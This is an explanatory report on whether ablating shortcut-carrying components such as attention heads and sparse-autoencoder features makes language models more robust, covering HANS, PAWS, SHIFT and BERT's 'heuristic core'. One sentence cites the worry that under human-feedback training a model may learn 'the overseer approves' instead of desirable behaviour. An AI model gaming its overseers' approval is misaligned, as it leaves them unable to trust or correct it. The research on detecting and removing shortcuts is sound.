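# Can removing shortcut components make language models more robust?

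## Shortcuts, model components and ablation

A language model is a neural network that learns patterns in text from a very large number of examples. Researchers can train such a model further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but models trained this way often learn a shortcut, which is to answer yes if the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The shortcut fails on "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", an example from *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024). The two sentences share every word, but the second does not follow from the first. If an identifiable part of the network detects the shared words, disabling that part could make the model better or worse at judging such pairs.

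The question matters for debiasing, which is any change to the data, training or network meant to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Most debiasing methods retrain the model, whereas disabling a known component leaves the rest of the network unchanged and can be undone.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut, or heuristic, is a simple rule that works on the training data but does not reflect the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore use at least three rules to tell them apart, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). It learned to use position,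 so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved to other corners.

Test data that resemble the training data are in-distribution (ID), and test data on which the training regularities no longer hold are out-of-distribution (OOD). An ID test cannot distinguish the three rules, because all three pass it. Distinguishing them requires bias-conflicting examples, on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a star in a moon's corner or the example of the doctor and the president.

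### Two tasks and the tests that break the shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The standard training set is MNLI, described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Crowdworkers read a line of real text and wrote three new sentences: one definitely correct given the line, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. MNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of English, 392,702 of them for training. One entailed pair, which a model can label correctly just by counting shared words, has the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" and the hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from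 American 11".

A model that predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise would get most such pairs in the MNLI training set right. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted 2,158 of these pairs where the answer is entailment and 261 where it is not. The 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second shortcut about the word "not".

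McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set that separates the overlap rule from real inference. It tests three versions of the rule. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words, as in the doctor and president example. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each heuristic, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model's "contradiction" and "neutral" answers both count as non-entailment.

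Half the pairs in HANS are entailed, so a model that follows only the shortcut scores near 100% on that half, near 0% on the non-entailed half, and near 50% overall. An overall score in the fifties therefore means the model relies almost entirely on the shortcut, although the score looks like random guessing. A model that picks among its three labels at random would instead get about two thirds of the non-entailed pairs right, which is one reason a rise on that half alone proves little.

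BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, nearly matched the pure shortcut pattern. The version that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI reached 84.1% on MNLI's own test set but got none of the subject-object swaps right. More recent runs look similar. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scores 52.4% on HANS overall, but only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed pairs for the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. HANS is a fair test, though harder than MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample, and crowdworkers averaged 76%, with about as many errors on entailed pairs as on non-entailed ones.

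Not all BERT models score low, however. The one Bhaskar and colleagues trained on the same data answers 86.7% of the subject-object swaps correctly. They observed, as earlier work had, that accuracy on MNLI levels off early in training, while accuracy on HANS starts to climb much later. HANS results for "BERT" can therefore differ widely between papers, and the effect of an ablation can only be judged by comparing the ablated model with the same model before ablation.

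The second task is paraphrase identification, which is deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), from the question-and-answer website Quora. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included it in *GLUE*, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. It has 364,000 training pairs there, and 63% of the pairs in the dataset are not paraphrases. In the copy hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and datasets, "Which is the best car in world?" and "What are the best cars in the world?" are labeled as duplicates. Word overlap is a good guide in this task too. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) report in *PAWS* that about 1,000 QQP pairs consist of two questions with exactly the same words in a different order, and that only 20% of those pairs are not paraphrases.

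PAWS supplies the missing counterexamples, such as the pair "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Zhang and colleagues made them by using a program to swap words of the same type within a sentence, keeping the results that a language model scored as natural English, and asking five people to judge each pair. BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP, the part of PAWS built from Quora questions.

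Only 31.3% of the PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so a model that answers "paraphrase" whenever the words match scores about 31%, compared with 50% for the equivalent shortcut on HANS. Some papers, including *The Heuristic Core*, report scores only on the non-paraphrases, where the same model scores 0%.

BERT can do better with additional training data. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training set, its accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose to 85.0%, with no loss on QQP. McCoy and colleagues got a similarly large improvement by adding HANS-like pairs to MNLI. They also point out that BERT probably already had the relevant grammatical knowledge, since other tests show that it can tell subjects from objects. On their reading, MNLI provided too little training signal for BERT to use that knowledge for inference.

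Current models pose a further complication because MNLI has been public for years and may have leaked into their training text. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had to restore a masked word in benchmark items. On the sentence-pair tasks, it restored the exact word in 43 to 70% of cases, but mostly by copying it from the other sentence. The rate fell to between 23 and 35% for words that occur only once in the item, which shows that word overlap had inflated the measure of memorisation.

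### The parts of a transformer

BERT is a transformer, like nearly all large language models since. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then revises these vectors in a series of layers. BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions that Google first released, has 12 layers, each containing two kinds of components.

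An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over all the tokens in the input and outputs the weighted average of vectors derived from them. BERT-base has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in total. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each token's vector separately, so the model needs attention to compare a premise with a hypothesis. If a head processing "doctor" in one sentence puts most of its weight on "doctor" in the other, it is a natural candidate for an overlap detector.

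What ties the components together is the residual stream, the running set of token vectors that passes through the whole network. A component does not overwrite the stream. It reads the current state and adds its output. If r is the state on entering a layer, a₁ to a₁₂ are the layer's heads and m is its MLP layer, then the layer computes

r′ = r + a₁(r) + a₂(r) + … + a₁₂(r)

r″ = r′ + m(r′)

and hands r″ to the next layer. (BERT also rescales the vectors after each addition, which the formulas leave out.) At the end, a small classifier turns the final state into scores for the labels.

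A head in layer 4 can affect the answer directly, because its output stays in the sum and can reach the classifier unchanged. It can also act indirectly through the components in layers 5 to 12, which all receive its output as part of their input and may use it. Disabling the head therefore removes its own contribution and changes the input to all those later components.

### Ablation

To ablate a component is to replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Let x be the input and h(x) the component's output, and write the network's answer as f(x, h(x)) to single that component out. The ablated network computes

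f(x, c)

where c does not depend on x. The effect of the ablation is the difference between the two networks' accuracy on the same test set. Nobody retrains anything in between.

The choice of c gives the three common variants.

- Zero ablation sets c = 0.
- Mean ablation sets c = [h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)] / n, the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets c = h(x′), the component's output on another input x′ drawn at random.

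The choice of replacement value can change the result. For example, a head's output along some direction might be 6 when the two sentences share all their words and 4 when they share none. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which no input produces. Later components may go wrong for that reason alone, even if they made no use of the difference between 4 and 6. Mean ablation uses a value near 5, which removes the overlap signal but keeps the constant part of the output. This disrupts later components much less, although the head may never produce 5 either. Resample ablation uses a real value, 4 or 6, from a different pair of sentences, so later components sometimes receive the wrong overlap signal, whereas mean ablation would give them none. Researchers usually average the results over many draws. Bhaskar and colleagues use mean ablation, with averages over the training data.

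### Subnetworks and pruning masks

Ablating one head at a time presupposes that one knows which heads to try. The alternative is to search over many components at once. A subnetwork is what remains of a model after the removal of some of its components, and a pruning mask is the list of zeros and ones that specifies it. With a mask entry z for each component, the network uses

z · h(x) + (1 − z) · c

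in place of h(x), so that z = 1 keeps the component and z = 0 ablates it. Sparsity is the share of prunable components or weights that the mask removes.

Structured pruning removes whole components. In the version that Bhaskar and colleagues use, a mask has one entry for each attention head and each MLP layer. BERT-base has 156 of these components, so a mask at 50% sparsity removes 78. The entries start as numbers between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts them to keep the subnetwork's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes sparsity toward a chosen target. A threshold then turns each entry into 0 or 1. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout.

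Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, the numbers inside the components. BERT-base has over 100 million of them. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) train a score for each weight and set to zero every weight whose score falls below a threshold. A head can then lose some of its weights and compute something different from before, which cannot happen when a mask keeps or drops whole heads. This flexibility makes unstructured masks powerful but harder to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues avoid them partly because such a mask can produce a subnetwork that behaves nothing like the original model.

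Meissner and colleagues assume that biased behaviour sits in particular weights, which can be removed without altering the others. If that holds for the overlap detector, ablating it should make the model more accurate on pairs like the doctor and the president. But later components may instead build their better features from the detector's output, as Bhaskar and colleagues concluded for BERT. In that case, ablating it should make the model less accurate on those pairs.

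## The case for removal: shortcuts as separate parts that can be switched off

Debiasing by ablation relies on the residual stream being a sum, which makes each label's score roughly the total of separate contributions from the components. If some of these contributions come from a shortcut and the rest from better features, removing the shortcut's contributions should let the better features determine the answer.

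The full argument has four premises:

1. An identifiable set of components computes the shortcut and does little else.
2. The model also computes better features, and these already affect its answer.
3. On bias-conflicting examples, the shortcut pushes toward the wrong label harder than the better features push toward the right one.
4. The better features do not depend on the output of the shortcut's components.

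If all four hold, ablating those components corrects the model's answers on bias-conflicting examples and costs little elsewhere.

The pair about the doctor and the president can illustrate the arithmetic. Let the margin be the model's score for "not entailed" minus its score for "entailed", so that a positive margin gives the right answer here. Split it into the shortcut's part, s, and everything else, g:

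margin(x) = s(x) + g(x)

Suppose s is −3 because the words match, and g is +2 because the subject and object have changed places. The margin is then −1, and the model wrongly predicts "entailed". Ablation replaces s(x) with a constant c. With c near 0, the margin becomes about +2 and the prediction is correct. On an ordinary entailed pair, where s might be −3 and g −2, the margin goes from −5 to about −2 and the prediction is still "entailed".

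Removal works only if the shortcut components are separable from the rest of the model. If the heads that detect shared words also have other functions, ablating them damages those functions, and if the shortcut is spread across hundreds of components, ablating a few won't remove it. The model must also have already learned better features, because ablation adds nothing. If training produced nothing better than word overlap, the model can only guess once the overlap signal is removed. The better features must also already affect the model's output. McCoy and colleagues noted that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, but that helps only if the distinction influences the entailment score.

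Independence is the hardest requirement to check because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. Strictly, the margin is s(x) + g(x, s(x)), so replacing the shortcut's output s(x) with c changes both terms. The simple sum holds only if g does not depend on s(x).

Ablation is attractive because it may work without counterexamples, since it only requires someone to recognise the shortcut inside the network. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that nearly all earlier methods need labeled data in which the shortcut predicts the label less well than the intended feature does. Sometimes nobody has such data. They worry, for example, about training on human feedback, where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" might predict the reward equally well.

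Researchers have also tried to remove shortcuts by training pruning masks (Meissner and colleagues) and by pruning neurons in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the most direct support for the argument comes from two experiments in which the experimenters knew exactly what the shortcut was.

### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and then looked for the components responsible for it. They trained GPT-2 to label IMDB film reviews A (negative) or B (positive). They used a program to find actors' names in the reviews and cut each review to two sentences, around a name where there was one. In the training data, one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They trained separate models with four different pairs of names, including the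 arbitrarily chosen Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage.

The resulting dataset, ActorCorr, has about 10,000 test reviews, each in three versions: with the original name, with the name tied to positive reviews, and with the name tied to negative reviews. To measure the damage, Eshuijs and colleagues defined the anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC). This is the accuracy that a model loses when the name points to the wrong label, averaged over the two kinds of review:

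ACAC = ½ [(P_original − P_wrong) + (N_original − N_wrong)]

where P and N are the accuracies on positive and negative reviews.

Putting the shortcut in only 0.3% of the training reviews was enough for the wrong name to cut accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3% on positive reviews and from 69.9% to 33.4% on negative ones, an ACAC of 33 points. (One passage of the paper gives the frequency as 0.03%, but it also gives the count as 72 reviews, which is 0.3% of 24,862.) The loss on negative reviews ranged from 24 to 51 points, depending on the pair of names. At a frequency of 1%, the models correctly classified only 1 to 7% of the negative reviews with the wrong name. At 0.1%, accuracy on negative reviews fell by about 15 points for two pairs of names and by less than 1 point for the other two.

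To locate the shortcut, the researchers used path patching, which is related to resample ablation. It needs a second version of each review, in which a random name of the same gender and token length replaces the shortcut name. It then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the review with the shortcut name and record the gap between its scores for the two labels.
2. Run it on the version with the random name and store every component's output.
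3. Run it on the shortcut version again, but insert one component's stored output and let the change reach only a chosen part of the network, such as the final scores.

If the gap changes a lot, that component was carrying information about the name along that path.

On 200 positive reviews with the wrong name, the direct effect on the scores came mainly from head 2 in layer 11 (GPT-2's last layer, counting from 0), and to a lesser degree from heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. Eshuijs and colleagues call these the label heads. A second round of patching showed that the label heads get their input mostly from MLP layers, especially the first.

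They infer that early MLP layers write features associated with the name into the residual stream at the name's position, and that at the end of the prompt, a label head puts much of its attention on the name and adds a vector that favors one label. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the state at the name's position contains nothing about the words that follow it. The label head therefore takes its evidence from a state that may leave out most of the review.

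This circuit accounts for much, but not all, of the shortcut. The researchers ran the model on reviews with random names and replaced only the circuit's activity with its stored activity from the versions with the negative name. On positive reviews, this lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 72.1%. The name itself lowered it to 63.5%, so the circuit reproduced 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, where the same name raises accuracy, the circuit reproduced 69% of the effect.

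Training with other names or frequencies also changed which heads were the main label heads, though they stayed within the last three layers. The shortcut was easiest to locate in the models that relied on it most. When it was rarer in training, more components were involved, and at the lowest frequencies the most important head responded to the shortcut name much as it did to a random name.

#### Finding and disabling the label heads

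Path patching requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore built a method for finding unknown ones, head-based token attribution. It first selects the heads whose output at the end of the prompt strongly favors one label. For each token i, it then computes

score(i) = Σ Aᵢ · LD(vᵢ)

The sum runs over the selected heads. Aᵢ is the attention a head puts on token i, vᵢ is the vector the head would write if it attended only to that token, and LD(vᵢ) is how far that vector moves the score for label A relative to label B. A high sum means the heads are taking a label from that token.

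The method separated shortcut names from random names about as well as LIME, an established technique, and with a wider gap between the two sets of scores. It needs only one run of the model, whereas LIME reruns the model on many altered copies of the input. On reviews without planted names, the method gave a high score to the "10" in the rating "4/10", which is a natural shortcut. But it also picked out words like "good", so the heads it selects probably carry some legitimate evidence too.

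Ablating the label heads tested the removal argument directly. The table shows the results, in percent, for one of the four models.

| Review | Name in the review | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive | Tied to positive reviews | 97.7 | 89.4 |
| Positive | Tied to negative reviews | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative | Original | 72.5 | 73.1 |
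| Negative | Tied to positive reviews | 31.6 | 61.8 |
| Negative | Tied to negative reviews | 88.7 | 74.8 |

The ACAC fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. Accuracy dropped on reviews where the name had pointed to the right label, but those correct answers had come from the shortcut. Nearly all the remaining harm from the shortcut is on negative reviews with the positive name, where accuracy is still 11 points lower than on the same reviews with their original names.

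This is close to what the argument predicts, but the position of the label heads helps. They are in the last few layers, so few later components can use their output for anything else. This nearly guaranteed independence, the hardest requirement to check. Eshuijs and colleagues also caution that later heads can compensate for an ablated one, and that other kinds of shortcut may work differently from names.

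### Gender and occupation: the SHIFT experiment

Attention heads are large units, and a single head may do several unrelated jobs. A single neuron may also do several. Marks and colleagues therefore ablated smaller units obtained with sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a component's output x as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x)

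Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is on the current input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to capture. Training penalises activity, so most f values are 0 on any given input. Many features have a clear meaning, such as "female pronoun". To ablate a feature, researchers set its f to 0 and leave the rest of the sum unchanged. Zero ablation is less disruptive for a feature than for a whole head, because 0 is a feature's usual value.

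Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. On grammar tasks, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The autoencoders' errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation in the outputs.

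The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly, and it was impossible to tell from the data whether the classifier was supposed to use gender or profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a linear classifier trained on Pythia's internal states got 61.9% of the professions right, while 87.4% of its answers matched the person's gender.

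Marks and colleagues then applied their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), in four steps.

1. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training set. The contribution is the change in −log C(y|x) when the feature's activity goes to 0, where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Ablating every feature in turn would take too long, so they approximated the change from gradients. This gave a circuit of 67 features.
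2. They inspected each of the 67 by hand, looking at the texts that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed when they ablated it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language in women's biographies.
3. They ablated those 55.
4. Optionally, they trained the classifier further on the same confounded data.

They never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. For comparison, they tested several other methods on the balanced set. Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier only on how closely a text matches a list of chosen concepts. The two "skylines" ablate the 55 features or the 55 neurons that contribute most to gender accuracy. Picking these requires the balanced set's labels, which SHIFT doesn't use. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced data. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy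 among the four groups.

| Method | Profession (%) | Worst group (%) | Gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 | 60.1 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 |

On this test set, a gender accuracy of 50% means that gender has no influence, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the shortcut. Features chosen by human judgment matched the feature skyline on average and did better on the worst group. Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even with the extra labels, ablating neurons left most of the bias. Whether a shortcut looks separable therefore depends heavily on whether the units are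 features or neurons.

Further training on the same confounded data, with the gender features removed, raised the classifier's average accuracy to the oracle's. The classifier had originally learned to use gender from this data, but without the gender features it learned to use profession. Ablation alone had left it with weights learned while gender was available, and those weights did not make full use of the evidence about profession.

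### How much of the shortcut was in single words

Hua (2025), in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this task, which uses the Bias in Bios dataset of biographies, is too simple to validate the method. Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the embedding, which turns each token into a vector before the first layer runs. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were ablated.

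An even simpler method, which needs no autoencoder, also worked. Hua deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, trained a classifier on Pythia's layer 1, and got 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group. Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas a person who inspects features might discover a shortcut that nobody suspected. But if SHIFT works here because it amounts to deleting gendered words, its success is weak evidence about shortcuts that no single word carries, such as word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences.

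### Automated versions of the test

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic measure of how good an autoencoder is. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human judge, and a faster variant has no judge at all and picks the features that contribute most to a classifier for gender. The result is a spurious correlation removal score:

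S = (A_ablated − A_before) / (A_oracle − A_before)

Each A is an accuracy on the intended label. A score of 0 means ablation did not improve accuracy, and 1 means it did as well as training on balanced data. The original SHIFT result, without further training, would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

Karvonen and colleagues reproduced the main finding in the original setting. Their classifier started at 59%. Ablating features from 16 autoencoders across the network raised it to 88%, and using the embedding autoencoder alone raised it to 86%, much as Hua found. Using a single autoencoder of a newer type, TopK, at layer 4 raised it to 90%. This strengthens the case a little, because it shows that ablating features at one well-chosen place in the network can be enough.

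The researchers also ran the test on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, where the classifiers relied mostly on profession. To get a measurable improvement, they had to reverse the task, treating profession as the shortcut and gender as the goal. With the best autoencoder, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. The method can therefore remove either attribute, which is good evidence that the model represents the two separately. It is weaker evidence for debiasing, because the larger model barely had the bias that SHIFT was designed to remove. How strongly a classifier relied on each attribute also depended on training settings such as the batch size.

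Most later work uses the score to compare autoencoders. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) includes it, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained with a new method score higher than standard ones on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. The score depends on how many features researchers ablate, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists standard settings from 2 to 500. Karvonen and colleagues call the right number an open problem.

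In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) ablated autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B to reduce demographic stereotypes while preserving the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. Ablating the features that contributed most to the biased answers reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model still recognised names as well as before. In a task about education levels, ablating features chosen the same way made overall bias worse. So even with fine-grained features, researchers have to test whether each shortcut is separable.

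### What the two tasks have in common

The successes with GPT-2 and Pythia-70M both involve shortcuts that the experimenters created. Eshuijs and colleagues inserted names into 72 reviews, and Marks and colleagues selected biographies so that gender and profession coincided completely. Both shortcuts depend largely on individual words, which makes them easy to locate.

A model can also solve both tasks without the shortcut. Judging whether a reviewer liked a film doesn't require an actor's name, and GPT-2 learned from more than 99% of the training reviews to judge sentiment by other words. A model can likewise recognise a nurse without knowing the person's gender, and the oracle's 93% shows that Pythia's internal states contain enough evidence to identify profession. Pythia had also learned its features from general text before anyone trained the classifier, so the confounded data did not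 train it to derive profession from gender.

Word overlap in natural language inference is different because models learn to rely on it from ordinary training data, where it usually gives the right answer, and because matching words is part of the task. In the example of the doctor and the president, a model has to match the words of the two sentences before it can compare their roles. The components that detect the match may therefore supply information that the better features need.

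## The case against removal: generalization built on the heuristic heads

Bhaskar and colleagues tested BERT on word overlap, a shortcut that nobody had planted. They found attention heads that seem to detect repeated words. Ablating the most important of these heads made the model much worse on the examples where the shortcut fails. If this is right, the better features depend on the shortcut's components, and the removal argument's premise that the two are independent is false for this model.

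The researchers used pruning to study what happens inside a model when it learns to generalize beyond its training data. They were not initially looking for overlap detectors.

### Twelve prunings of the same model

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT-base on MNLI for five epochs and another on QQP. They then trained structured pruning masks, with mean ablation, to find subnetworks that imitate each model. They used no pairs from HANS or PAWS in this search. At each target sparsity, they repeated the search with 12 random seeds, which changed only the pruning, so all 12 subnetworks came from the same fine-tuned model. The masks could have removed MLP layers but never did, so the subnetworks differ only in which attention heads they keep.

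The researchers tested the subnetworks on MNLI and on four kinds of non-entailed HANS pairs, chosen because the full model handled them best:

- **Swap:** the subject and object change places, as in the pair about the doctor and the president.
- **Preposition:** the premise contains a phrase such as "by the manager" in "The tourist by the manager saw the artists", and the hypothesis rearranges its words.
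- **If-clause:** "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The actor ran".
- **Reported clause:** "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not entail "The tourists shouted".

The swap and preposition pairs test the lexical overlap heuristic, and the other two test the constituent heuristic. The full model scored 86.7% and 73.5% on the overlap pairs but about 33% on each kind of constituent pair. Its accuracy on most other kinds of non-entailed pair never rose much during training.

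At 50% sparsity, every subnetwork stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but accuracy on if-clauses ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetwork that scored 50.2% beat the full model on if-clauses but scored only 19.5% on swaps. Another scored 41.4% on swaps and 18.0% on if-clauses. Pruning had therefore damaged different abilities in different subnetworks, and this damage was not visible in their MNLI scores. Someone who prunes a model to reduce running costs and checks only ID accuracy could remove most of its ability to generalize without noticing.

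At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still got 74 to 76% on MNLI, compared with 83.3% for the full model, but almost all of them failed on almost every kind of pair where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They did slightly better than the full model on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. BERT can thus achieve a large part of its MNLI accuracy with fewer than half of its heads and little more than the shortcut.

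OOD accuracy fell fairly steadily as sparsity increased, and no subnetwork sparser than 30% generalized as well as the full model. The QQP model followed the same pattern, with varied results on PAWS at 30% sparsity and almost no generalization at 60%.

### The competing-subnetworks account

Research on grokking offered a ready explanation for these results. In grokking, a network gets every training example right but stays near chance on new examples for a long time, then abruptly generalizes to them.

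In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied grokking in a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network had to learn those positions from 1,000 training examples. To find which neurons mattered, they ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that gave the same predictions as the whole network.

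This group of neurons became orders of magnitude smaller when the network began to generalize, and by the end of training only 6 or 8 were left. Their weights had grown rapidly just before the transition, while the weights of the other neurons slowly shrank. Merrill and colleagues concluded that two largely separate subnetworks had competed to determine the output. The dense one, which generalized poorly, dominated at first, and the sparse one then took over.

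Fine-tuned BERT also generalizes late. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). Accuracy on MNLI and QQP levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. With longer training, the model averaged 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work.

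Tu and colleagues traced the late rise to rare counterexamples in the training data. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) Removing the non-entailed pairs with the most overlap sharply reduced accuracy on HANS, eventually to near chance for most of the pretrained models. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. BERT was also slow to fit these counterexamples. Its average training loss on them took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than its loss on the whole training set.

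If BERT's late generalization worked like grokking, one subnetwork would apply the overlap shortcut and a separate one would compare the roles of the words. Ablating the shortcut's subnetwork would then leave the other intact, just as the removal argument requires. Bhaskar and colleagues derived two predictions from this account:

1. Subnetworks that generalize and subnetworks that don't should consist of different heads.
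2. The model's effective size, meaning the size of the smallest subnetwork that performs as well as the full model, should shrink as the model starts to generalize.

Neither prediction held for BERT.

### Nine heads in every subnetwork

Nine heads appeared in all 24 MNLI subnetworks, 12 at 50% sparsity and 12 at 70%. Bhaskar and colleagues call these the heuristic core because they are present even in the subnetworks that only apply the shortcut. Among the other heads, those that were common at one sparsity also tended to be common at the other (rank correlation 0.82).

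If each of the 12 sparser subnetworks had kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number of heads in all of them would be

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008

Exceeding chance is weak evidence, though, because all the masks were trained to imitate the same model on the same kind of data. The stronger evidence is that the subnetworks that partly generalize also contain the nine heads, so none of them got its partial success from a separate set of heads.

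The heads' attention patterns look simple. Four of the nine put much of their attention on words that occur in both sentences. In the swap example, they link "doctor" to "doctor" and "president" to "president", although the words have swapped places. Other core heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next token. Those in the higher layers are harder to interpret but often attend to the special token that separates the two sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that they may collect information from the whole input.

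The QQP model has a core of eight heads, several of which also link repeated words. Five of the eight are in the MNLI core too. The two models had the same pretraining but different fine-tuning data, so some of these heads may have detected repeated words before any fine-tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues leave that question open.

The core also forms early. When the researchers pruned a checkpoint of the MNLI model from just before its HANS accuracy began to rise, they found the same nine heads in the subnetworks. The heads that later helped BERT answer bias-conflicting pairs therefore developed in a network that already contained the core.

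### Effective size rises as BERT generalizes

To test the prediction about size, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. For a test set D, the effective size is

size(D) = the smallest |S| for which |A_full(D) − A_S(D)| ≤ 3

where S is a subnetwork, |S| is the number of components in it, and the A terms are accuracies in percent. They tried sparsities in steps of 5 points, averaged the accuracies over three pruning seeds, and took the highest sparsity that met the condition.

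On MNLI, the effective size stayed roughly flat throughout training. On the HANS pairs, and on an equal mix of MNLI and HANS, it rose steeply when OOD accuracy rose. The opposite happened in grokking, where a small subnetwork replaced a large one. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns a core of heads that compute simple features, then generalizes by adding heads that use the core's output. The report calls these added heads counter-heuristic heads.

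This evidence is incomplete because the masks were trained only to match the model on ordinary training data, so the search could have missed a small subnetwork that generalizes well. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) show how much the pruning data can matter. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. The correct rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary, but the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary gives the same result here. The two rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", and the training data contained no questions made from such sentences.

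Ahuja and colleagues pruned a partly trained model that got 30% of the bias-conflicting sentences right, and obtained very different subnetworks depending on the mask's training data:

| Data used to train the mask | Accuracy on bias-conflicting sentences (%) |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30 |
| Ordinary training data | 23 |
| 100 bias-conflicting examples | 100 |
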